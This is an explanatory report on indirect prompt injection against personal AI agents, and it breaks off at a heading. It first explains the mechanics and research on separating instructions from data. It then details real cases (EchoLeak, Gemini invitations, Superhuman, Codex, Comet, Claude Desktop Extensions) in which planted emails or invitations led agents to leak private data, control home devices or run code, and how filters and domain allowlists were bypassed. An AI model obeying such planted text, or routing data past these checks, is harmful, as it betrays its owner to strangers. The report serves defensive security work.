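# Untrusted content and high-privilege actions in personal AI agents

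## How can an email give orders to a personal AI agent?

A personal AI agent is a language model that is connected to one person's accounts, files or computer and can act on that person's behalf. The model only produces text, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a mailbox, adding a calendar entry, editing a document or running a program. Such agents spread quickly in 2026. OpenClaw, a free assistant that Peter Steinberger built to work through its owner's messaging apps, had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also released agents that year, Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work.

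A personal AI agent reads a lot of text written by strangers while it has the owner's power to send messages, spend money, delete data and run programs. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can send the agent a message. If the message contains an instruction, the model may carry it out as though the owner had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

### One request, step by step

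Suppose the owner types "Summarise today's mail". The model cannot open a mailbox, so the surrounding software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the company that made the agent. Next are descriptions of the tools for listing, opening and sending messages, followed by the owner's request.

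The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request for the software to run a function, here one that lists today's messages. The software runs the function with the owner's login, adds the resulting list of senders and subject lines to the end of the context, and gives the whole context back to the model. The model then outputs more tool calls to open the messages, and the software adds the body of each message to the context.

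At this point the context holds the maker's instructions, the owner's three words and perhaps several thousand words by whoever wrote to the owner that day, all in one run of text. The model produces its next output from all of this text. Usually that output is a summary, and the loop ends, but it can also be another tool call. If a sender has written a request addressed to the assistant, such as to forward certain messages to another address, the model may produce a call to the sending function. The software runs that call with the same login it used to list the mail, and the call contains no record of whose text led to it.

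An email's sender can give an agent orders without breaking into anything. The agent's maker can't simply stop incoming text from influencing what the agent does, because useful tasks depend on that influence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes, so the agent could not do the job without taking information from them.

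### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was given a passage to translate into French but followed instructions in the passage instead. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Developers were building applications by joining their own instructions to the user's text and sending the combined text to the model. In one of Goodside's examples, the model followed the directions in the passage even though the developer's part included a long warning that the passage might contain misleading directions.

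In this direct form, the attacker is the user, and the main risk is to the developer, whose secret prompt may leak or whose bot may post something embarrassing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user writes the instruction, which they called indirect prompt injection. They planted text in sources that an application would retrieve by itself, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. They listed email as one possible route and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read mail, access personal data and send mail. They noted that the same abilities would let a malicious message spread between mailboxes like a computer worm.

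*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's role as changing from attacker to victim. The attack also scales differently, since one poisoned web page can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop the safety rules its maker trained into it, so that it does something it would normally refuse. A stranger who writes to a mail agent may want only a forwarded message, and forwarding messages is part of the agent's job. The difference matters for defence because, as Brodt and colleagues observe, an attacker may need no jailbreak when the planted instruction asks for something the model ordinarily does.

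### Why the model does not keep the two apart

Developers use special markers to divide a chat model's input into roles, typically system, user, assistant and tool. They usually aim to train the model to prioritize system text over user text, and user text over tool results. An email that arrives through a tool call gets the tool label, so the model is supposed to use it as information but never follow instructions in it.

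However, the label is also just text in the model's input. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it only predicts the next token from all those before it. It has to learn from examples how much weight to give a label, along with thousands of other cues. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore classes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

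Several groups have measured how well models follow the labels that separate instructions from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) added an unrelated instruction to an ordinary task, once among the instructions and once in the input text. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction in the first case and not in the second. None of the models they tested reliably separated instructions from data, and neither careful prompting nor extra training fixed the problem.

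Part of the reason is that an ordinary model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same list whether the token appears in the owner's request or in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) modified models to use different embeddings for instructions and data. If E(x) is the ordinary embedding of token x, the modified models use E(x) when the token belongs to an instruction and R·E(x) when it belongs to data, where R is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). Scores for separating instructions from data rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. These were small models without safety training, so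 the absolute figures don't show how commercial products would perform. Still, the modified models sometimes followed instructions in the data even though the embeddings marked every token of it as data.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they then tested text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label, the classifier mostly classified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. On their account, the model infers who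 is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which a stranger can control.

An instruction's position in the context also affects whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 openly downloadable models harmless contradictions, such as two rules for naming the fields in a file, and varied where each rule appeared. When the rules came from the user, a tool result or a saved note, in either order, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69 to 89 per cent of decided cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so in 51 to 58 per cent. An email always enters the context after the request that led the agent to open it. The models mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92 per cent of decided replies to two-way conflicts, so an owner would rarely learn of it. The study used short, neutral instructions and no attacks, so it provides evidence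 of how models weigh sources but only indirect evidence of how often a hostile email succeeds.

The strongest current systems are much harder to fool than these experiments might suggest, but nobody can identify anything in the models that makes fooling them impossible. In August 2026 Anthropic published a commissioned test of its coding agent, Claude Code, running in a mode where an automatic check decides whether each action may go ahead. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation. The attempts came from 72 scenarios. Even if they had been 720 independent draws from all possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent (by a statistical rule of thumb, three divided by 720), and attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

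### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers can point to the mechanism that prevents an older weakness, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program inserts a visitor's typed name directly into an SQL command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, so no name can become a command.

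Willison chose the word "injection" because of this parallel with SQL injection, and in September 2022 he hoped for the same fix, a model that would take instructions and data through separate inputs. One GPT-3 variant already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but attacks through the input field still worked. Four days after his first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

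The comparison with SQL injection fails because SQL has a grammar. A parser, which works out the structure of a command, can decide whether each character is code or a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that English offers no such test, because "please forward this" is the same sentence in a prompt and in an email, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. Damage from SQL injection is also mostly confined to one database, while a successful prompt injection can affect whatever the agent can reach. Prompt injection is also a matter of chance, since the same email may fail on one day and succeed on another.

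David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the analogy is dangerous for this reason. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he worried in December 2025 that web developers would wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query that may never come. Narisetty and colleagues still group prompt injection with other injection attacks, but they draw a different lesson from the comparison. They argue that databases and web browsers became safer when engineers changed the structure of their systems, and that better recognition of malicious input had never been enough. The two views are compatible. If that structure cannot be built into the model, it has to be built into the system around it, and David C also recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do.

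### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf. The program and its permissions are both legitimate. The trick works because the program holds authority from one party, takes a request from another, and has no way to match each request to the authority that belongs to it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an email can trigger a payment when an agent delegates work. A user asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the original task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every check along the way confirms the caller's identity without establishing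 whether the owner wanted a payment.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" differently, for an agent with wider permissions than its own user, such as an office assistant that can open the salary database for an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The owner of a personal agent is entitled to everything the agent can access, and the person borrowing the agent's authority is the stranger who wrote the email.

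Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by attaching the right permission to each request. David C doubts that anyone can do this inside a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". To estimate the stakes, he suggests assuming that an injection can cause as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that broad or long-lived permissions that the current task does not need make that worst case worse.

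### Theft, and damage without theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together expose an agent to exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place an attacker can read. The agent has access to private data, it can receive text from strangers, and it can send information out. If any one of these conditions is missing, this kind of theft can't be completed.

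Connecting an agent to a single mailbox is enough to complete the trifecta, because the inbox holds private data and receives text from strangers, and the agent can send mail out. Data can also leave in the address of any web request, including a request to load a picture. Willison listed more than a dozen assistants in which researchers had found this combination between 2023 and 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. That is a reasonable choice where the vendor controls every tool, but an owner who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the trifecta without noticing.

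Preventing an agent from sending data out does not stop an attacker who wants it to change something. NCSC's *Exercise caution building off LLMs* described a hypothetical case in August 2023. A bank gives its customers an assistant, and an attacker sends a customer a transaction with an instruction hidden in the reference line. When the customer asks whether spending is up this month, the assistant reads the transactions, follows the hidden instruction and transfers money to the attacker, without any secret leaving the bank. The same applies to attacks that delete files, cancel meetings or run commands on the owner's computer.

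Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a design guideline from 2025, lists the power to change things among the properties that make an agent risky. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule for covering what his own trifecta left out, but he objected to its diagram. The diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe if the agent had no access to private data. Willison pointed out that this combination can do harm by itself. For example, an agent with the power to delete a calendar can do so without reading anything confidential.

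### What the attacker can and cannot do

Disagreements about whether a defence works are often about what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues set out the assumptions that have become standard. The attacker controls at least one source the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can revise the text and try again, but cannot tamper with the model, the software that enforces the rules or the owner's request. The defender wants to protect the data the agent can read and the consequential actions it can take, which are tool calls with effects that matter outside the conversation, such as a payment, a message, a deletion or a command.

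On these assumptions, only the system prompt and the owner's words count as trustworthy. Messages from other agents and the agent's own saved notes do not, since either may contain a stranger's text. The weakest assumption is that the owner's words can be trusted, because people paste in text that others wrote. Greshake and colleagues described an attacker who adds an instruction to text that a victim copies from a website into a chat. The instruction is then labelled as the owner's words, so a defence that relies on labels treats it as trustworthy.

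An attacker who uses email can keep trying, because sending another message costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 per cent, a hundred emails would give the attacker a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, and an attacker who can see the failures may improve on them. This arithmetic is still why Willison says that 99 per cent, which would be respectable for a spam filter, is a failing grade in application security.

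## How have emails, invitations and documents been used to steal private data?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly taken private data from widely used assistants by sending the user an email or a calendar invitation. The researchers told the vendors before publishing, and the vendors confirmed or fixed the flaws, so there is little doubt that the attacks worked. It is less clear how reliably they worked, because most published accounts describe demonstrations and give no success rates. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection for AI agents.

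### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by emailing an employee. The group named the attack EchoLeak, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. The attacker's email contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could pick up the email and add the text to the context alongside the employee's own documents. The instructions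 then led the model to pick out sensitive information and put it into the address of an image in its answer.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send an email by itself, but the attack did not require this. The employee's browser automatically tried to load an image whose address contained the data, and that request sent the data to the attacker's server. The attacker exploited the employee's permission to read company information. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files it had retrieved.

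Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier, a separate model trained to recognise prompt injection, missed the email because it read like instructions to its human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker. Copilot can also name the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but Aim Labs found that the email could suppress this too.

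Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May 2025. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public information, write that Copilot now removes some kinds of links and images from external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

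The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores assume that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could tamper slightly with data. Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and the entry contains no later CISA assessment.

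Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of the attacks that researchers had already demonstrated on other assistants. Both descriptions are fair. The image trick was old, but Ravia argues that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very limited data. EchoLeak needed an email and a question the employee might have asked anyway.

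Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. However, Copilot would then miss relevant information in those emails. They also recommend stricter lists of permitted domains. Microsoft already had a list of this kind, but an attacker could use one permitted address to reach any address not on the list.

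### Fourteen attacks on Gemini assistants

EchoLeak affected an assistant for office workers. In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described similar attacks on consumer assistants that could also control a phone and a home. The researchers used their own accounts to test Google's Gemini web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and placed the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. The paper lists shared documents as a third way to deliver the instructions, but the attacks it describes in detail all used invitations or emails.

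Google Calendar automatically shows invitations from strangers unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. The researchers expected most people to have kept the default. Some of the likely attackers would get past a stricter setting because the victim knows them, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend.

The user then asked the assistant about upcoming events or recent emails. In many of the attacks, nothing visible happened until the user sent another ordinary message, such as a thank-you. The delay came from how Google had built the assistant. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone. These agents can't start one another, and each has a private context, but their output goes back to the orchestrator, which can start any of them. When the calendar agent returned a list of events, the orchestrator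 received the planted title too and acted on it at the next turn.

The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. The table gives their risk rating for each one, followed by the lower rating they gave it assuming certain defences were in place.

| Threat class | Scenarios, with risk before and after the assumed defences |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech (High, Low); spam (Medium, Very Low); phishing (Very High, Medium) |
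| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation (Low, Very Low) |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium, Very Low) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows (Critical, Medium); switching on a boiler (High, Low); switching on lights (High, Low) |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file (Medium, Very Low); locating the user (High, Low); streaming video of the user (Critical, Medium); stealing meeting details (Very High, Medium); stealing emails (Critical, Medium); a worm (Critical, Medium) |

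Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation. The researchers made the assistant read out an abusive message and recommend a crowdfunding project they had chosen. They argued that an attacker could use this for phishing by replacing the crowdfunding link with one to a fake site, which people might trust more because it came from Google's assistant. Long-term memory poisoning changes the notes that Gemini saves about its user, so it can affect later conversations. The paper relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger for this class of attack.

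In tool misuse, the agent that reads the planted text also carries out the harmful action. For example, the calendar agent deleted one of the user's events. In automatic agent invocation, the agent that reads the text triggers another agent, so text planted in a calendar event's title could cause an apartment's windows to open. This attack steals no data, but a burglar could enter through an open window.

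Automatic app invocation worked only on Android, where the assistant could open other apps. Opening a Zoom meeting link started streaming video of the user into the attacker's meeting. Opening a web page revealed the phone's IP address, and so its approximate location. Attackers could also use this feature to steal other data, because the assistant could put private information into a web address before opening it. In one demonstration, the assistant sent out the titles of six meetings this way.

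The email theft demonstration took only the subject line of one email, much less than "emails" in the table suggests. The researchers did not build the worm, but they argued that stolen contacts would let a message spread between mailboxes, as Greshake and colleagues had foreseen.

### How the researchers scored the risk

The paper's best-known figure is that 73 per cent of the threats posed a High to Critical risk. The researchers rated the threats using a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each scenario for impact and likelihood, then used a fixed table to combine the two scores into a risk rating.

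The impact score is the highest of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Opening a window has a negligible financial impact, a severe safety impact because a burglar could get in, and a critical privacy impact because someone could photograph the user at home. Its overall impact is therefore critical.

The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Under the paper's definitions, the window attack gets 3 for needing only a laptop or phone, 2 for needing the skills of a computing graduate, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for depending on a common user request. The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A very likely attack with critical impact is a Critical risk.

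Thirteen of the 14 scenarios are rated very likely. Phishing is rated only "likely" because the user also has to type in their details, which lowers the score for that factor to 0 and the average to about 2.2. Because likelihood varies so little, the overall ratings mostly reflect impact, and a very likely attack needs only a moderate impact to be rated High. This is why switching on someone's lights is in the same High-to-Critical group as filming them.

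The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios High or above, which is 71 per cent. The published 73 per cent would fit 11 out of 15, so they may have counted the video attack twice, having carried it out by both invitation and email. More importantly, the percentage is a share of the scenarios they chose to study. The likelihood score measures how little effort an attack takes, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. It provides strong evidence that an ordinary attacker could carry out these attacks on Gemini in early 2025, but it can't be used to estimate how many users would have fallen victim.

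### Google's response and the lower rating

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement for the paper, Google said it had extended its confirmation requests, so users had to approve risky actions involving their documents, messages, other apps or home devices. It had also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google said it had re-run the original attacks with many variations and the defences had held, but it gave no figures.

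The statement's description of the attacks as "theoretical" understates them, because the researchers had run most of them on the live products and sent Google the videos. According to the paper, the protections Google had publicly described were either ineffective or not yet in place at the time of the study.

The lower ratings in the table are easy to mistake for a test of Google's fixes. The researchers did not repeat their attacks against the repaired assistants. They assumed a set of five defences that they had proposed themselves:

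- agents that can't see one another's context
- fixed rules for spotting abnormal inputs and outputs
- a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside content
- user confirmation for operations that involve outside data
- limits on how many agents or tools can run in one step

They then estimated that getting past all five defences would take a cluster of specialised processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. The six factors became 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average about 1.17. The likelihood fell from "very likely" to "unlikely", and no scenario then rated above Medium.

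The cutoff for "unlikely" is 1.2, so this result depends on very small differences in judgement. If any one of the six factors were one point higher, the average would be 1.33 and the attacks would count as "moderately likely". The six scenarios that fell to Medium, including video streaming and email theft, would then rate High. The estimate also assumes that attackers would need expensive equipment and rare expertise, a belief about attacks on AI systems that the same paper set out to disprove. The five defences may well help, but the lower rating is based on the researchers' opinion of how much they would help.

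### A new calendar entry as the way out

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo published another attack on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the attacker put instructions in the event's description, and Gemini followed them when the user asked about their schedule. Gemini summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new event that the attacker could read, and showed the user only a harmless reply.

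The attacker used two of the user's permissions, one to read private meetings and one to create events. The data stayed inside Google Calendar but became visible to the attacker. No web request went to an unfamiliar server, so neither a list of permitted domains nor link checking would have stopped the theft.

Miggo also stressed that the planted text read like a plausible user request, so a filter for suspicious wording would be unlikely to catch it. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, but SecurityWeek didn't report what Google changed. Google had said in mid-2025 that users now had to approve potentially risky operations on their data. If Miggo tested after that change, either creating a calendar event did not count as risky or the attack bypassed the approval step.

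OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a similar flaw in Google's business products Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search that exposed data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs. The security firm Noma Labs found the flaw, and Google patched it.

### Superhuman and a permitted Google domain

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor sent a Superhuman user an email containing planted instructions. The user did not have to open the email for the attack to work. When the user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, it retrieved every message from the past hour, including PromptArmor's. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, PromptArmor's report, says that one answer leaked the full text of several sensitive emails containing financial, legal and medical information. In another test, one answer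 leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

The data left through an image address, as it had in EchoLeak. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from Google's document domain. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified that rule as the root cause. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data included in a requested web address. When the user's browser tried to load the "image", it submitted the emails to the attacker's form.

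PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released the first proper patch a day later. It patched other parts of its product range on 18 December and released more patches on 11 January 2026, after PromptArmor had reported further problems.

The further findings did not depend on Google's domain. Superhuman's mail assistant could open any web address to answer questions, so it could leak private data by opening an address on the attacker's server that contained the data. A related product, Superhuman Go, could read the web page a user was viewing and search their connected email accounts. PromptArmor planted instructions on a page of product reviews. When the user asked for help with the bad reviews, the assistant found an email with quarterly financial results and leaked the figures through a one-pixel image.

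PromptArmor found the same weakness in Grammarly's document editor but considered it less serious. The assistant seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions, so its context would rarely contain both private data and a stranger's text.

In April 2026, four months after Superhuman fixed its flaw, PromptArmor used the same method, an image that submits a Google form, to extract data from OpenAI's Codex. Codex began as a coding agent, but a new update called Codex for Everything had connected it to email and many other services. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asked Codex to review their emails. Codex leaked the full contents of several without asking the user to approve anything. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April, and the service that handles such reports for OpenAI confirmed it on 14 May. OpenAI has since fixed it.

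### From an invitation to the files on a computer

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini and Superhuman mostly took data the assistants could reach through online accounts. In March 2026, Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced a set of flaws in AI browsers that let attackers go further. It called them PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which criminals persuade people to run harmful commands on their own computers.

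Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that started with a calendar invitation for a job interview. The user asked Comet to accept the meeting. Text further down in the invitation sent the agent to the attacker's website, where instructions led it to the user's files. The agent found and read a file of dummy passwords, then opened a web page whose address included the file's contents.

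Any browser can display files from the computer it runs on. This is normally safe because only the user can tell it to, but in Comet the agent could open them itself. The agent merged the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, in which reading files looked like a step towards accepting a meeting. Zenity Labs calls this "intent collision". In one run Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had been stolen. When the agent worked in the background, Comet displayed no warning.

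Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed Comet's code to stop the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the attack no longer worked. This fix removed the agent's access to the private data, while most of the other known fixes blocked a route by which data could leave. Removing access is the sounder approach where users rarely need it. Zenity reports getting past the block twice by writing the file's address in other ways, so at least the first version did not block every form of the address.

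A second attack targeted 1Password, a password manager. According to Zenity Labs, Comet's agent could enter the user's signed-in 1Password account, read the stored secrets and send them out through ordinary web requests. It could also change the account's settings, including its password, and lock the owner out. 1Password attributed the problem to how Perplexity's browser carried out tasks, not to its own product. The Decoder reported that both companies had released fixes but that users had to switch some of them on, which left the default configuration exposed.

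To prepare the first attack, Zenity's researchers set up two Google accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many different requests. An attacker who has done this may need to send the real victim only one invitation, so limits on how often a stranger can contact someone would be of little use. Zenity points out that the rehearsal is noisy, which gives the company running the agent a chance to detect it.

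### What a list of permitted domains can't check

A content security policy checks which domain a request goes to, but not who will be able to read the data there. Large domains host many services, some of which store or forward whatever anyone sends them. This is how attackers could use Teams and Google Forms to extract data, even though Microsoft and Google are trustworthy companies. An agent that opens web pages can also leak data that way, which a policy on images doesn't cover, and one that writes to a shared calendar can leak data without contacting an outside domain. Vendors therefore have to examine every feature that lets an agent write something another person can read, or request an address that the model has composed. By the end of 2025, Willison had filed 41 blog posts under exfiltration attacks. Posts don't correspond exactly to separate flaws, but the count shows how often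 people find ways to extract data that vendors had missed.

The term "zero-click" is misleading for the attacks on Copilot, Gemini, Superhuman, Codex and Comet, because in each one the user first asked the assistant for something. Nassi and colleagues called their own attacks "1/2-click" for this reason, and several of those also needed a second message from the user. Users didn't have to click a link in any of these cases or, in the email attacks, open the hostile message. OECD lists GeminiJack as requiring no user interaction, but sources have used the same words for EchoLeak and the Miggo attack, which took effect only after the user asked a question.

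Requiring the user to make a request before an attack can start offers little protection when a request to summarise the day's mail is enough. It does limit the attacker's control over timing, and in EchoLeak the user's question also had to lead Copilot's search to retrieve the attacker's email. Nassi and colleagues warned that attacks would not need a user request at all if the assistant processed messages as they arrived, for example to summarise notifications.

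| Case | What arrived | What the user did | Authority borrowed | How the data left | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Reading company mail, files and chats | Image request relayed by a permitted Teams service | Fixed on Microsoft's servers; reportedly strips some links and images |
| Gemini assistants, 2025 | Invitation or email | Asked about events or mail, often followed by another message | Reading mail and calendar; controlling home devices and apps | Web page address; Zoom video | More confirmations, link checks and classifiers |
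| Gemini calendar, Miggo | Invitation | Asked about their schedule | Reading private meetings; creating events | New calendar entry | Fixed, details not reported |
| Superhuman | Email | Asked for a summary of recent mail | Reading the mailbox | Image request that submitted a Google form | Disabled the features, then patched them |
| Codex for Everything | Email | Asked for help reviewing mail | Reading the mailbox | Image request that submitted a Google form | Fixed, details not reported |
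| Comet, local files | Invitation | Asked Comet to accept a meeting | Opening files on the computer | Web page address | Blocked the agent's access to local files |
| Comet, 1Password | Planted web content, such as an invitation | Asked for a routine task while signed in to 1Password | Reading stored passwords; changing account settings | Web requests | Added protections, some of them optional |

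## How has inbound content led to code running on a user's computer?

Perplexity could stop Comet's agent from opening local files because people rarely need a browser agent to do that. Other personal agents are useful because they can work on their owner's computer, and some have a tool that runs any command the model writes. If an attacker's text determines the command, the attacker has achieved code execution, which means running commands of their choice on the victim's machine. Those commands can copy saved passwords, delete files or install a program that keeps running after the conversation ends.

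### From reading to running

An agent might have two tools, one that reads the owner's calendar and one that runs commands. The owner asks the agent to deal with today's events, one of which came from a stranger and describes a job to do on the computer. The model reads the event and writes a call to the command tool to do that job, and the tool runs the command with the owner's permissions.

Both tools worked correctly. The calendar tool returned the right events, and the command tool ran the command it received. But once an agent has both tools, anyone who can send an invitation may be able to influence what runs on the computer, even though the calendar tool seems low-risk because it only supplies text.

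A software bug can also let inbound content run code on a user's computer. In 2025 the security firm Koi Security found that three of Anthropic's own add-ons for Claude Desktop, which connected it to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, put outside text into commands without making it safe first, the same kind of mistake that allows SQL injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, Anthropic fixed all three, and Koi verified the fixes that September. A tool that is supposed to run whatever command it receives can't be fixed this way.

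### The Claude Desktop Extensions case

Claude Desktop connects Anthropic's model to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed. A small program called an MCP server gives the model tools, such as reading a calendar or editing a file. A Claude Desktop Extension is an MCP server in a package that the user can install with one click.

On 9 February 2026 the browser security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use a single Google Calendar event to take over a computer with Claude Desktop Extensions installed. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which Claude could read a calendar and use a local extension that executes code. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained a request, neither hidden nor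 disguised, to fetch a program and run it, and Claude did so.

Chrome extensions run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. LayerX found that Claude's extensions had no sandbox and could read any file, run commands, use stored passwords and change the operating system's settings. LayerX called this "full system privileges", but Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* points out that the extensions have the same permissions as the user's account. On most personal computers, those permissions are enough to reach everything the owner cares about.

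LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. But the attack requires both a source that strangers can write to and an extension that can run commands. LayerX didn't report how many of those users had both, so the number open to this attack may have been much smaller.

### Why Anthropic declined to fix it

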